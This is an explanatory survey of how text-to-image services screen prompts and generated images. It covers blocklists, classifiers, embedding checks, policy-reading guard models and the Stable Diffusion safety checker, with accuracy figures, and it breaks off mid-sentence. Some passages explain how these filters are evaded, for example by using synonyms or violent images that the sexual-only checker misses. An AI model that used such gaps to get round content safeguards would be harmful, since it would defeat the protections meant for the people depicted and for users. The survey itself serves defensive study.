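# Auditing the inputs and outputs of text-to-image models for harmful use: existing methods and their coverage

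## What does it mean to audit a text-to-image model's inputs and outputs?

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. Many also accept an uploaded photograph or drawing and edit it as the user asks. *LatentStore* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Midjourney produces over 34 million images a day and that Adobe Firefly has produced more than 29 billion since its launch in 2023. These models can also produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or convincing photographs of events that never happened. The companies that run them try to prevent such uses.

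Much of this auditing consists of two automatic checks. An input audit examines the prompt and any uploaded image before the model generates anything, and an output audit examines the generated image before the user sees it. Companies and researchers more often call these checks "filters" or "moderation". *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes both as conventional machine-learning systems that work alongside the generator. The service stops inputs that look harmful from reaching the generator and withholds generated images that look harmful.

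### One request, from prompt to picture

Suppose a user asks for a fox reading a newspaper on a park bench. The request goes through these stages:

prompt → input audit → text encoder → step-by-step generation → decoder → output audit → display

Many services also rewrite the prompt before it reaches the image model. *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) describes a system in which a separate language model expands short or vague requests into detailed ones, and calls such rewriting standard practice. A service could therefore check the user's original prompt, the expanded version, or both.

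The text encoder, a language model, then turns the words into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The generator starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time, typically over 20 to 50 steps, while the embeddings steer each step towards a fox, a bench and a newspaper. These steps produce a compact grid of numbers (the "latent"), which can't be viewed as a picture until a decoder expands it into pixels in a single pass.

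Almost all the computation happens between the input audit and the output audit. Wang and colleagues timed Stable Diffusion 3.5, an open model from 2024, on three graphics processors, and found that denoising took 4 to 6 seconds per image and decoding took 33 to 67 milliseconds. A service saves this time by blocking a request at the input rather than the output. The saving is shrinking as models get faster. The fast version of *Lens* needs only four steps and 0.84 seconds.

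In some newer systems, image generation is part of a language model. OpenAI built it into GPT‑4o in March 2025, whereas its earlier DALL·E 3 was a separate image model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) notes that the new system can also take images as inputs and transform them. Auditors can still check inputs and outputs, but the input audit now has to cover images as well as text. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which describes a later product in the same line, an automatic monitor checks all text and image input to the image tool and then checks the final image before the user sees it.

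### Other safeguards, and another sense of "audit"

Companies also clean their training data, which changes what a model can draw, whereas an audit judges a particular request or picture. Cleaning reduces unsafe outputs but does not eliminate them. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model several times on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. They then gave each version 10,000 test prompts, 9,000 of them written to elicit unsafe pictures. With 9.6% unsafe training images, 26.4% of the outputs were unsafe. With none, 16.6% of the outputs were still unsafe. Ordinary prompts produced about 1% unsafe images regardless of the training data. The same group ran its test prompts through 17 open models released between 2022 and early 2026 and found that the unsafe share rose by about six percentage points a year, so newer models still need audits.

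A developer can also train the model itself to refuse requests, instead of using a separate check. Google Cloud tells developers who use its Gemini image models that a refusal by the model usually arrives as text, while a block by a safety filter arrives as a reason code. These terms are not always used consistently. OpenAI uses "upstream refusals" for a set of language-model checks that run before a request reaches the image model, although these checks fit the definition of an input audit.

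"Audit" also often means an inspection by outsiders, who send a sample of prompts to a company's system and study the results. An input or output audit instead runs inside the service on each request. For example, in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) inspected five commercial models from outside. They sent 161 prompts about people to each model and met some form of blocking in 24% of the 805 attempts. *Vipera* (2025) presents a tool for similar inspections, in which people probe image models for bias and offensive content.

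### What each check has to go on

An input audit examines only the prompt, so it has to predict what the image will show, and a prompt's wording is an unreliable guide to that. Riccio and colleagues tried the prompt "an image of visitors viewing a nude sculpture in a museum" on five models. All five blocked it, along with every other prompt containing the word "nude", and the researchers concluded that the services were probably matching keywords. A check that considers the whole sentence should handle this prompt better, but it would still be predicting the image, and one prompt can lead to many different images because generation starts from random noise. Midjourney warns its users that an innocent prompt will occasionally produce something unsuitable, which only a check on the image can catch.

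An output audit can examine the generated image instead of predicting it from the prompt, but the image doesn't show why the user requested it. For example, a woman might upload a photograph of herself and ask to appear in front of the Eiffel Tower for a holiday card. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid the use of a person's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". Her card complies with this rule, but a stranger who made the same card to deceive her employer would break it, even though the two images could be identical. The word "me" in the prompt might suggest that the user is the person pictured, but it doesn't prove consent either.

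Google Cloud's table of safety categories shows how one company divides its checks between the prompt and the image. Google checks both for sexual content, violence, hate, children and celebrities. It checks only the prompt for vulgar language, toxic language and personal information such as home addresses. It checks only the image for people or faces, when a developer's settings exclude them. Most of this division makes sense, because swearing is a matter of language and a face can be detected only once there is an image. It is harder to explain why Google checks only the prompt for "dangerous content", since current models can write legible text into an image, unless one of its broader image categories covers this.

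### What counts as harmful

Most discussions of these checks cover some subset of sexual content, violence, self-harm, hate, child sexual abuse material (CSAM), likenesses of real people, deception and copyright. These categories are fairly stable, but each service defines what falls under them in its own written policy.

Definitions of violent content vary. For their experiments, Hao and colleagues counted only "extreme and realistic" acts of violence, blood, body parts or viscera. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines*, which require everything on the service to be "Safe For Work", class any blood as gore, along with images of someone shooting or bombing another person. Adobe defines violence as threatened or actual physical force that causes or is likely to cause injury, death or psychological harm, and grades depictions from mild to graphic. An oil painting of a cavalry charge with a few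 bloodied soldiers would break Midjourney's rule as written. It would probably rank low on Adobe's scale, and it might not count at all for Hao and colleagues.

The services have conflicting rules on nudity. Midjourney tells users to avoid it altogether. The SpaceXSI *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers the Grok chatbot, prohibits sexualising children, "undressing" real people and pornographic likenesses, but contains no general ban on adult content. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that Elon Musk has said Grok is supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults. One company's output audit should therefore block some pictures that another company's should allow.

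Riccio and colleagues compared the written rules of five providers in mid-2024. All five named harassment and hate, explicit sexual content, violence and "shocking" material. Only three named self-harm, and only three named risks to minors. OpenAI did not name risks to minors at the time, but its November 2026 policy covers them at length and bans CSAM "whether or not any portion is AI generated". Riccio and colleagues also object that "shocking" and "deception" have no fixed meaning across cultures, and that companies in one country in effect set the standard for users everywhere.

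Developers also change their rules under pressure. In January 2026 xAI, as Grok's developer was then called, stopped the chatbot's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that this followed widespread criticism that the tool was victimising women and children. An OpenAI post, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, describes how the company intends to revise its rules in response to real-world feedback.

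Hao and colleagues call the choice of what to filter a "normative governance decision". This choice affects how test results should be read, because a check's decision is a mistake only relative to some policy. If two research groups define "violence" differently, and one reports a score of 90% and the other 80%, the gap may reflect their definitions more than the quality of the checks.

### Counting the mistakes

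Most checks produce a score rather than a plain yes or no. A classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, gives each item a score for each category, usually between 0 and 1. *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, Google Cloud's guide for users of its image model, gives a sample response in which one picture scores 0.1 for pornography and 0.2 for violence. The service picks a threshold and blocks anything that scores above it.

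Imagine 100 requests, of which 20 are harmful under the service's policy:

| | Check blocks | Check allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless requests | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the check flags: 16 of 20, or 80%. The other four are misses. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful: 16 of 24, or 67%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the check flags: 8 of 80, or 10%. It is easy to confuse the last two. This check stops only one harmless request in ten, and yet a third of everything it stops is harmless. (Where harmful requests are rarer than one in five, the same recall and false positive rate give a lower precision.)

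If the service raises the threshold so that the check blocks 12 of the harmful requests and 2 of the harmless ones, precision rises to 86% and the false positive rate falls to 2.5%, but recall drops to 60%. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, so the service needs a better classifier to reduce both.

A threshold also means little without knowing how a model's images score. Hao and colleagues scored 40,904 images for sexual content, all from a model whose training data they had already cleaned. To block the top 5%, they would have needed a threshold of about 0.09. A developer who had chosen 0.5 in advance would have blocked fewer images, perhaps hardly any. However, their percentile rule blocks 5% of images regardless of how many are harmful. They offer it as a starting point and say that the right threshold depends on the audience and the use.

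### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Many checks on prompts and images rely on the embeddings that the text encoder produces, or on similar ones. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds, that a model assigns to a text or an image so that similar meanings get similar lists. One can think of each list as an arrow from a common starting point. Two arrows that point in nearly the same direction represent nearly the same meaning.

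Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions agree. For two embeddings a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. As a toy example with two numbers each, let "dog" be (0.8, 0.6), "puppy" (0.6, 0.8) and "tax form" (−0.6, 0.8). All three arrows have length 1, so only the top of the fraction matters. Dog and puppy score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and dog and tax form score −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.

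CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021, learned from images paired with their captions. It places images and text in the same embedding space, so a program can compare a picture directly with a phrase. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that image generators of the Stable Diffusion type typically use CLIP's text encoder instead of training their own. How similar two embeddings must be to count as a match depends on the task. *Lens* treated two training images as near-duplicates when their CLIP embeddings had a similarity above 0.985, a very strict cut-off meant to find copies. A safety check that looks for related meanings has to use a lower one.

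*Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) describes the common design for this kind of prompt filter. The service keeps a set of prompts that express unsafe concepts, computes the embedding of each new prompt, and discards the prompt if its embedding is too close to that of any prompt in the set. With cosine similarity, the service blocks a prompt p if cos(f(p), f(q)) > τ for any stored prompt q, where f is the text encoder and τ is the threshold. This similarity reflects a prompt's subject matter far better than its purpose. A request for an image of museum visitors around a nude sculpture can be close to a request for pornography because both involve naked bodies, and whether the filter blocks it then depends on τ.

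## How is a prompt checked before an image is made?

A service can check a prompt in four main ways. It can search the prompt for banned words, score it with a trained text classifier, examine the embedding that the image model computes from it, or give it to a language model together with a written policy. Some services combine these methods. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 checked the text with a word list and a language model, and the image with a classifier, according to *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024).

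### Blocklists

A blocklist is a list of banned words and phrases. A program converts the prompt to lower case, searches it for each entry, and stops the request if it finds one. This takes almost no computing time and needs no training data. The operator can see which entry caused a block and can add or delete entries in seconds. *DiffGuard* (El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Midjourney blocks words such as "blood" and "breast", although the company has not published how its filter works.

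Whoever writes the program has to decide what counts as a match. If it looks for the letters anywhere in the prompt, "breast" blocks prompts for a robin redbreast and "blood" blocks prompts for a bloodhound. If it looks only for whole words, it allows both animals but misses "bloody" and "bleeding" unless they are listed too. Either way, the program ignores the rest of the sentence, so it treats a prompt for a nude sculpture in a museum the same as one for pornography.

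A blocklist can also miss harmful prompts that use synonyms for the listed words. Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts about 145 harmful concepts, along with an equal number of harmless prompts, then tested a blocklist of those concepts on all the prompts. The blocklist classified 89.5% of them correctly when the harmful prompts contained the listed words, but only 48.2% when the researchers replaced those words with synonyms. This is slightly worse than guessing, because the list blocked a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones.

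A longer list catches more synonyms, but each new entry can also match harmless prompts by accident. In a second test with 578 concepts, the blocklist classified only 80.5% of prompts correctly, even when the harmful ones contained the listed words. Accidental matches may explain some of the difference from the first test, although the two tests also used different prompts.

Keywords do much better in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a collection of prompts for testing image models. Its keyword list detects 92.9% of the risky prompts, though GPT-4o extracted the keywords from those same prompts. The result shows that harmful prompts usually contain telltale words, but a service has to write its list before it receives the prompts.

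### Text classifiers

A text classifier learns from examples that people or programs have labelled as safe or unsafe, so it can respond to combinations of words instead of single ones. *DiffGuard* (2024) describes both the training data and its classifier's mistakes in detail.

The researchers first collected about 250,000 texts, 60% of them safe. The safe ones included 40,000 ordinary image captions and 70,000 prompts written for DALL·E. Unsafe image prompts are hard to find in public, so they used substitutes: 20,000 captions of sexual images from the web, 4,000 titles of gore videos, and 41,000 descriptions of film scenes from the parental guides on IMDb, the film database. They also added 66,000 Wikipedia comments, about a third of them abusive. They had found 575,000 captions about nudity but discarded most so that the subject would not dominate the training.

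The researchers then trained three small language models, with 67 to 125 million parameters, on these texts. Training took between 40 minutes and an hour and a half. For each text, the model produces a probability ŷ that the text is unsafe, and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, added up over all the texts:

loss = −[w_safe (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ) + w_unsafe y log ŷ]

Here y is 1 if the text is labeled unsafe and 0 if it is labeled safe. Each weight w is one minus that label's share of the data, so if 60% of the texts are safe, safe texts get a weight of 0.4 and unsafe ones 0.6. The loss for confidently passing an unsafe text is therefore 1.5 times the loss for an equally confident flagging of a safe one. The researchers wanted this difference because they considered misses worse than false alarms.

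They tested the filter on 1,433 prompts an earlier research group had assembled from the forum 4chan and ordinary captions. The version they chose to compare with other filters missed 6.1% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe ones.

Small differences in prompt format changed these rates a great deal. The smallest model wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe prompts when it received them as users would type them, but only 10.1% when the researchers first removed capitals, punctuation and numbers. On another set of 600 prompts, this cleaning reduced the medium-sized model's false positive rate from 52.2% to zero but raised its miss rate from 2.1% to 20.1%. A service that gives a published classifier text in a slightly different format could get very different results from the published ones.

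El Khader and colleagues also tried a classifier that needs no examples of unsafe prompts. It uses a language model trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another to check whether the prompt implies that the text belongs to an unsafe topic. At a threshold of 0.95, precision and recall were both 96%. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 raised recall to 98% and reduced precision to 95%. The researchers recommend the lower threshold when missing an unsafe prompt would be especially serious.

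A trained classifier's typical mistakes come from its training data. In the *DiffGuard* data, every description from the IMDb parental guides has the label "unsafe", including the descriptions of violence. A prompt for a painting of Waterloo may well resemble a parental guide's description of a war film, and the training data gives the classifier little basis for distinguishing them.

### Checks on the image model's own embedding

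A check can reuse the embeddings that the image model's text encoder computes for every prompt, which adds little computation. The check then examines the same representation of the prompt that the model uses to generate the image.

Comparing a prompt's embedding with those of banned concepts by cosine similarity works poorly without further training. When Liu and colleagues tried this with CLIP on their 145 concepts, it classified 67% of prompts correctly where the harmful ones used the listed words and 57% where they used synonyms. Most words in a prompt are unrelated to any given banned concept, but they still affect the prompt's embedding.

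*Latent Guard* adds a small trained layer to deal with this. It works as follows:

1. The operator writes a list of banned concepts, and the program computes and stores an embedding for each.
2. When a prompt arrives, the image model's text encoder processes it as usual.
3. For each concept c, the trained layer gives more weight to the words in the prompt that are related to c and produces an embedding of the prompt for that concept.
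4. The program blocks the prompt if cos(h_c, h_p,c) > τ for any concept c, where h_c is the concept's stored embedding, h_p,c is the prompt's embedding for that concept, and τ is the threshold.

The researchers trained the layer on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. For a prompt about a man's murder, a language model wrote a harmless version in which someone kisses him instead. Training moves the violent prompt closer to the concept "murder" and the harmless one further from it. The researchers measured performance by AUC, which is how often a check ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (guessing gives 0.5). On synonyms, *Latent Guard* scored 0.91 when its training included the harmless prompts and 0.61 when it didn't.

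The finished *Latent Guard* system correctly classified 86.7% of prompts when they used the listed words and 82.4% when they used synonyms. The blocklist was slightly better on the listed words but, as described above, useless on the synonyms. *Latent Guard* took about a millisecond to compare a prompt with 578 concepts. In tests with lists of up to 3,000 concepts, the slowest configuration took 35 milliseconds.

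Its main advantage over an ordinary classifier is that the operator can change the list without retraining. If a country elects a new president, the operator can add the name the same day. But the list limits what the system can find. On a set of prompts from another research group, accuracy was 79% with all 578 concepts, 60% with half and 55% with a tenth.

*GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) turns a prompt's embedding back into readable text. It uses a language model trained on 10 million image captions and their embeddings to reconstruct a caption from its embedding alone. This training did not require labelling captions as safe or unsafe. When a prompt arrives, the model writes out what the embedding appears to mean, and the system searches this reconstruction for 25 banned words. It also measures how similar the reconstruction is to the original prompt and blocks the request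 if the two are too different.

An operator reviewing a blocked prompt can read the reconstruction instead of having only a score. The whole process took 0.059 seconds on a data-centre processor. It can run while the image model is working, so the user doesn't have to wait for it, and the service can stop the image partway if the prompt fails the check.

When Yang and colleagues set the threshold so that *GuardT2I* caught 95% of harmful prompts, it wrongly flagged an average of 19% of harmless ones. The rate ranged from under 1% to 42% across six collections of difficult prompts. When they also caught 95% of harmful prompts, OpenAI's moderation service wrongly flagged an average of 28% of harmless ones and Microsoft's flagged 63%.

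Almost all of *GuardT2I*'s performance came from the similarity check. On four of the collections, the word list alone averaged an AUC of 0.60, while the similarity check alone averaged 0.95. The similarity check finds prompts whose wording and embedding don't match. In a plainly worded request they should match, even if it is harmful, so for such requests the system depends on its list of 25 words.

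### How the 2024 systems have held up

Two years later, an independent group, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), tested both systems on older and newer image models in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*. They set each check's threshold so that it flagged 5% of 300 ordinary harmless prompts, then measured how many harmful prompts it caught in collections about nudity and violence. They included an open text classifier from 2022 for comparison. In a separate test, they ran each check on 1,600 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

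| | Harmful prompts caught, at a 5% false positive rate | Harmless look-alikes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (2022) | 25% | 38% |
| *Latent Guard* | 40–43% | 14–16% |
| *GuardT2I* | 40–42% | 26–33% |

These results are much worse than those in the original papers, partly because the collections consist of difficult prompts, many of which researchers designed to defeat safeguards. Recall on everyday traffic is probably higher. Li and colleagues were also promoting their own detector and had an interest in showing that it clearly outperformed the others. But the *Latent Guard* paper had already reported that its detector's accuracy fell from 87% on the researchers' own prompts to 70% on one of the outside collections. The averages also combine very different results for different harms. *GuardT2I* caught about 84% of the prompts in one collection on nudity and 17% in one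 on violence.

A filter threshold that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary prompts can flag several times that share of harmless prompts about anatomy or war. A reported false positive rate therefore means little without knowing which harmless prompts the researchers used.

Many recent image models use language models with several billion parameters as their text encoders, whereas the CLIP encoder beneath *Latent Guard* has 63 million. The larger encoders produce richer embeddings, so newer embedding checks can work with a very small classifier. *InGuard* (Zeyu Wang, Xiaodan Li and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) averages the embeddings of all the words in a prompt and passes the result to a network of 6 to 16 million parameters. The network grades the prompt from 0 to 5 for sexual content and for gore, and also checks for five cartoon characters that stand in for copyrighted material.

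The researchers compared this network, on five image models, with two separate text classifiers more than ten times its size. It wrongly flagged 3.8% to 6.6% of harmless prompts, depending on the image model, while the separate classifiers flagged 8.0% and 13.1%. It also graded sexual content correctly slightly more often, about 93% to 94% of the time against 89% and 91%. The training and test prompts came from the same process, so the network could perform worse on prompts from elsewhere, as *Latent Guard* did. The paper also reports accuracy over all the grades instead of recall, so it is unclear how many of the network's remaining mistakes were harmful prompts it had missed.

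*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-layer network to score the embedding at the very end of the prompt, where the encoder gathers the meaning of the whole text. It let through at most 5.5% of harmful prompts on any test set, whereas commercial moderation services let through between 2% and 99%. Every harmless prompt still produced an image, but that doesn't mean the false positive rate was zero. *SafeGuider* alters the prompts it flags instead of refusing them, so a user whose prompt is wrongly flagged still gets an image, though perhaps not the one they asked for.

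Li and colleagues' detector has the best recent figures for recall and false positive rate together. It caught 92% to 96% of the harmful prompts at the same 5% setting as in the table, and wrongly flagged 5% to 8% of the harmless look-alikes. But it needs the image model to run the first 15 of 50 generation steps, so it is more than a check on the prompt. These results suggest that the older checks miss a good deal of information that becomes available once the image model starts working on a prompt.

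### Guard models that read a policy

All the methods described so far require someone to translate the service's rules into a word list, a set of concepts or thousands of labelled examples. A guard model can instead use a policy that the operator writes in ordinary language. The model receives the policy and the prompt together, reasons about whether the prompt breaks any rule, and returns a verdict. The operator changes the rules by editing the policy.

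OpenAI released an open example, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. It comes in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and handles only text. Developers can download and run it, read its reasoning, and choose how much it reasons before answering.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which each model received several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave the right verdict under every policy. The 120b model scored 46.3% and the 20b model 43.6%. GPT-5, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 43.2%, and the model from which OpenAI built the 120b version scored 32.5%. Under this all-or-nothing scoring, a model's score can be much lower than its accuracy on each policy. For example, a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time,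 independently of the others, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

OpenAI also tested the models on two public collections of text, using F1, a score that is high only when precision and recall are both high. On a moderation dataset from 2022, both versions scored 82.9%. On questions that users had put to a chatbot, the smaller version scored 79.9% and the larger 79.3%. A service therefore seems to gain little from using the larger one. But these scores only measure how well the models judge whether text is harmful, and judging an image prompt also requires guessing how the scene will look.

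The main drawback of checking prompts with a large language model is that it is slow. *Latent Guard* (2024) tested a model with 7 billion parameters as one of its baselines, and the model took 0.38 seconds per prompt. That is hundreds of times longer than *Latent Guard*'s own method takes and nearly half the time the fast version of *Lens* needs to make a picture, although the hardware differed. But the language model was about as accurate on prompts with synonyms (76%) as on prompts with the listed words (75%).

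OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard is too slow and expensive to run on everything. The company uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its internal version of the guard model checks. Sometimes the guard model finishes checking only after the user has received a response, and OpenAI intervenes then if necessary. An image service has less need for these late checks, because generating an image often takes several seconds and the guard model can run during that time.

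The company also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate than a model that works directly from a policy. The choice between them therefore depends partly on how stable the rules are, because a service starts with no examples for a new rule and needs time to collect them.

A guard model's written reasoning is useful but not fully reliable. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including rules that do not appear in the policy. The model's explanation for stopping a prompt may be plausible without being the real reason, whereas a blocklist match shows which word stopped the prompt.

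It is also unclear how much the reasoning contributes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares models that reason before they answer with small ones that only output a label. On text prompts, the small models averaged 78.0 and 77.8 points and the best reasoning model 78.7. The gap was wider on images, at 65.5 versus 70.9 on one test and 82.4 versus 86.5 on another. For text-only prompts, a quick label therefore seems nearly as good on average. Reasoning may be worthwhile when the user uploads a picture, or for the small share of prompts that are ambiguous, where an average would hide its benefit.

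### One medical illustration, four checks

Suppose a lecturer asks for "a labelled medical illustration of a breast with ductal carcinoma, in cross-section". The request is harmless, but it names a body part that also appears in many requests for sexual images. The verdicts below are predictions based on how each check works.

A blocklist that contains "breast" will block the prompt, and one that doesn't will probably allow it. The words "medical illustration" make no difference.

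A text classifier like *DiffGuard* might block or allow a medical prompt that mentions breasts. Its unsafe training examples include thousands of sexual captions, many of which presumably mention breasts, and its safe examples are mostly everyday scenes and artistic prompts. The medical words may lower the prompt's score, but if few of the training texts were about anatomy, they may not lower it below the blocking threshold.

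The two embedding checks could disagree. *Latent Guard* compares the prompt with each banned concept, so the lecturer's prompt is more likely to pass if the list contains "pornography" but not "nudity". Its training should also help, since it had to separate pairs of prompts that share most of their words. *GuardT2I* might block the prompt for a reason unrelated to nudity. Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes raises false alarms over rare terminology. If its language model can't recover "ductal carcinoma" from the embedding and writes something vaguer, the reconstruction will differ from the prompt and the similarity score will fall.

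A guard model's verdict should depend on the policy. If the policy bans sexual content but permits medical and educational images, the model can reasonably allow the illustration. If the policy tells users to avoid nudity altogether, as Midjourney's does, blocking the illustration might be correct, even though the lecturer would find that absurd. In that case the policy is at fault, and the operator can fix it by adding a sentence. To get the same result from a text classifier, the operator would need to collect several hundred anatomical prompts and retrain it.

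### What the text leaves open

Even a perfect check of the prompt can't fully predict what the picture will show, because the result also depends on the image model. *InGuard* tested five open image models on the same sexual prompts, generating one picture per prompt and using a vision-language model to judge the results. The share of pictures judged risky was 77% for HunyuanImage 2.1 and 31% for a version of FLUX.2.

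Blocking all of these prompts would stop 77 risky pictures per hundred requests on the first model, along with 23 that the judge would have passed. On the second model, it would stop 31 risky pictures and 69 others. The prompts are the same for both models, so this difference cannot be predicted from their wording. *InGuard* partly accounts for it by setting separate blocking thresholds for each image model, which corrects for a model's average behavior but not for chance variation from one picture to the next.

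The uncertainty affects harmless prompts too. In the worst benign category, up to 3.2% of the pictures were risky even though the prompts didn't ask for risky content. A prompt check could have prevented those pictures only by blocking harmless requests.

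## How is a finished image checked before it is shown?

An output audit runs after the decoder has produced an image, and it must check each image separately. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a model that can generate several images from one prompt, and one of them may be unsafe when the others are not.

The methods for checking finished images resemble those for prompts. Some programs compare an image's embedding with a stored list of concepts, others are trained on images that people have rated, and guard models check the image against a written policy. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) needs separate methods, mainly because the law prevents most developers from possessing examples.

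### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

The developers of Stable Diffusion released a small output audit with the model in 2022. Hugging Face's *safety checker*, a copy of the published code, contains the whole procedure:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into an embedding.
2. The program computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and 20 stored ones. Three of these stand for "special care" concepts and 17 for banned concepts.
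3. Each concept has its own threshold, which the program subtracts from the similarity. A result above zero counts as a match.
4. The program tests the special-care concepts first. If one matches, it adds 0.01 to every score it computes afterwards, so the rest of the check is slightly stricter.
5. If any of the 17 banned concepts matches, the program turns every pixel black. It also logs a warning that suggests trying another prompt or different starting noise.

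The program therefore blocks an image x if

cos(f(x), cᵢ) − τᵢ + a > 0

for any banned concept i, where f is the image encoder, cᵢ is the concept's stored embedding and τᵢ is its threshold. The adjustment a is 0.01 after a special-care match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a beach photograph has a similarity of 0.195 to a banned concept whose threshold is 0.200 (both numbers are invented). Its score is −0.005, so the user sees the photograph. A special-care match never blocks an image by itself, but if this photograph also matches a special-care concept, its score rises to 0.005 and the user gets a black rectangle.

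A developer can make the whole check stricter by raising the starting value of a. According to a comment in the code, this also filters more benign images. The program computes a score for every concept but returns only the picture and a yes or no, so a developer has to change the code to see which concept matched.

The code loads each concept as a list of numbers, without a name. Boykis (2022) examined the code but could not tell what the 17 concepts were, and noted that the tuning was manual and relied on human judgement. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), Rando, Paleka and colleagues found that the concepts are sexual. The checker therefore blocks a picture of a stabbing only if its embedding happens to lie close to a sexual concept. This gap is harder to notice in lists of numbers than it would be in a blocklist of 17 sexual words.

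The checker also blocks many harmless images. Schramowski (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, chose not to use it in image-editing experiments because of its high false positive rate, but considered it suitable for warning users and for withholding possibly inappropriate images. A false positive does less damage in a live service, where the user can try again, than in an experiment that counts unsafe images.

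### Q16 and moral ratings

Q16, another classifier from 2022, covers much more than sex. It is named after question 16 in a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks whether any of the data might offend, threaten or upset viewers. Its developers trained it on the Socio-Moral Image Database, whose photographs volunteers had rated on a five-point scale from immoral to moral. They used photographs with an average rating below 2.5 as examples of inappropriate images.

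Like the Stable Diffusion checker, Q16 works with CLIP embeddings, but it learns two reference embeddings from the rated photographs instead of using a list of concepts chosen by its developers. One reference is for inappropriate images and the other is for the rest, and a new image gets the label of whichever is closer. A single label covers cruelty, violence and other unpleasant subjects, so a service can't use it to tell which subject caused a block or to allow one subject while blocking another.

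The volunteers' average rating acts as an unwritten policy. If half the volunteers give a photograph of a hunter with a dead deer a 1 and the other half give it a 4, the average is 2.5 and the photograph counts as acceptable, but one more low rating would make it inappropriate. Volunteers from another country might have rated it differently.

Q16 also performs poorly on pornography because, as Schramowski explains, its training data contains little or no explicit nudity. *Safe Latent Diffusion* therefore pairs it with NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts, and counts an image as inappropriate if either flags it. This setup counts only exposed genitalia as nudity, so other provocative images pass. Combining the checks this way catches everything that either one catches, but it also produces the false alarms of both. If each wrongly flags 5% of harmless images, the pair will wrongly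 flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how often their errors overlap.

### Guard models that look at the picture

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so an operator can give it a picture and a written policy and ask whether the picture violates the policy. *T2ISafety*, a set of tests for image models, includes a guard model of this kind, ImageGuard, and prints its instructions. The instructions define nine categories of unsafe content in a sentence or two each. The model must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the image is unsafe, name the violated categories on the second.

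LlavaGuard, an open model from a German research group, also returns a verdict and a category, and adds a short written reason. Google's ShieldGemma 2 has 4 billion parameters, compared with LlavaGuard's 7 billion. ShieldGemma 2 checks an image against one policy at a time and answers yes or no with a probability, so the operator can set a threshold as with an ordinary classifier.

These models follow different policies. ImageGuard has categories for intellectual property and public figures, and it defines the latter only as "depictions of well-known individuals", so an ordinary portrait of a president counts as unsafe. LlavaGuard has no category for public figures, but it has categories for weapons and drugs, animal cruelty, and disasters or emergencies that ImageGuard does not list separately.

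A guard model can use evidence in the image that a prompt check lacks. In the lecturer's illustration of breast cancer, that evidence includes the labels, the cross-section and the absence of a person. But ImageGuard's definition of sexual content includes nudity and makes no exception for medicine, so a guard model that applies it literally could still block the illustration.

A vision-language model does not necessarily follow such instructions well without special training. The developers of ImageGuard began with a general model, InternLM-XComposer2, and trained it on tens of thousands of labelled images, most of them AI-generated. They measured F1, the score that combines precision and recall, before and after:

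| Category | General model | ImageGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Intellectual property | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Public figures | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| Identity documents | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| Illegal activity | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Disturbing content | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Violence | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| Hate | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Humiliation | 0.00 | 0.47 |

The general model was of little use in any category. Current vision-language models are far more capable and would presumably do better. Still, the size of ImageGuard's improvement over the general model suggests that it learned its nine definitions mostly from the labelled examples, so it might not follow a definition as well if an operator rewrote it. The test set contained only about 500 images for the first group of harms and 500 for privacy, so each category's score is based on few images.

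The same researchers compared ImageGuard with people. They labelled pictures by hand from HunyuanDiT, an image generator that had contributed nothing to the training data, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

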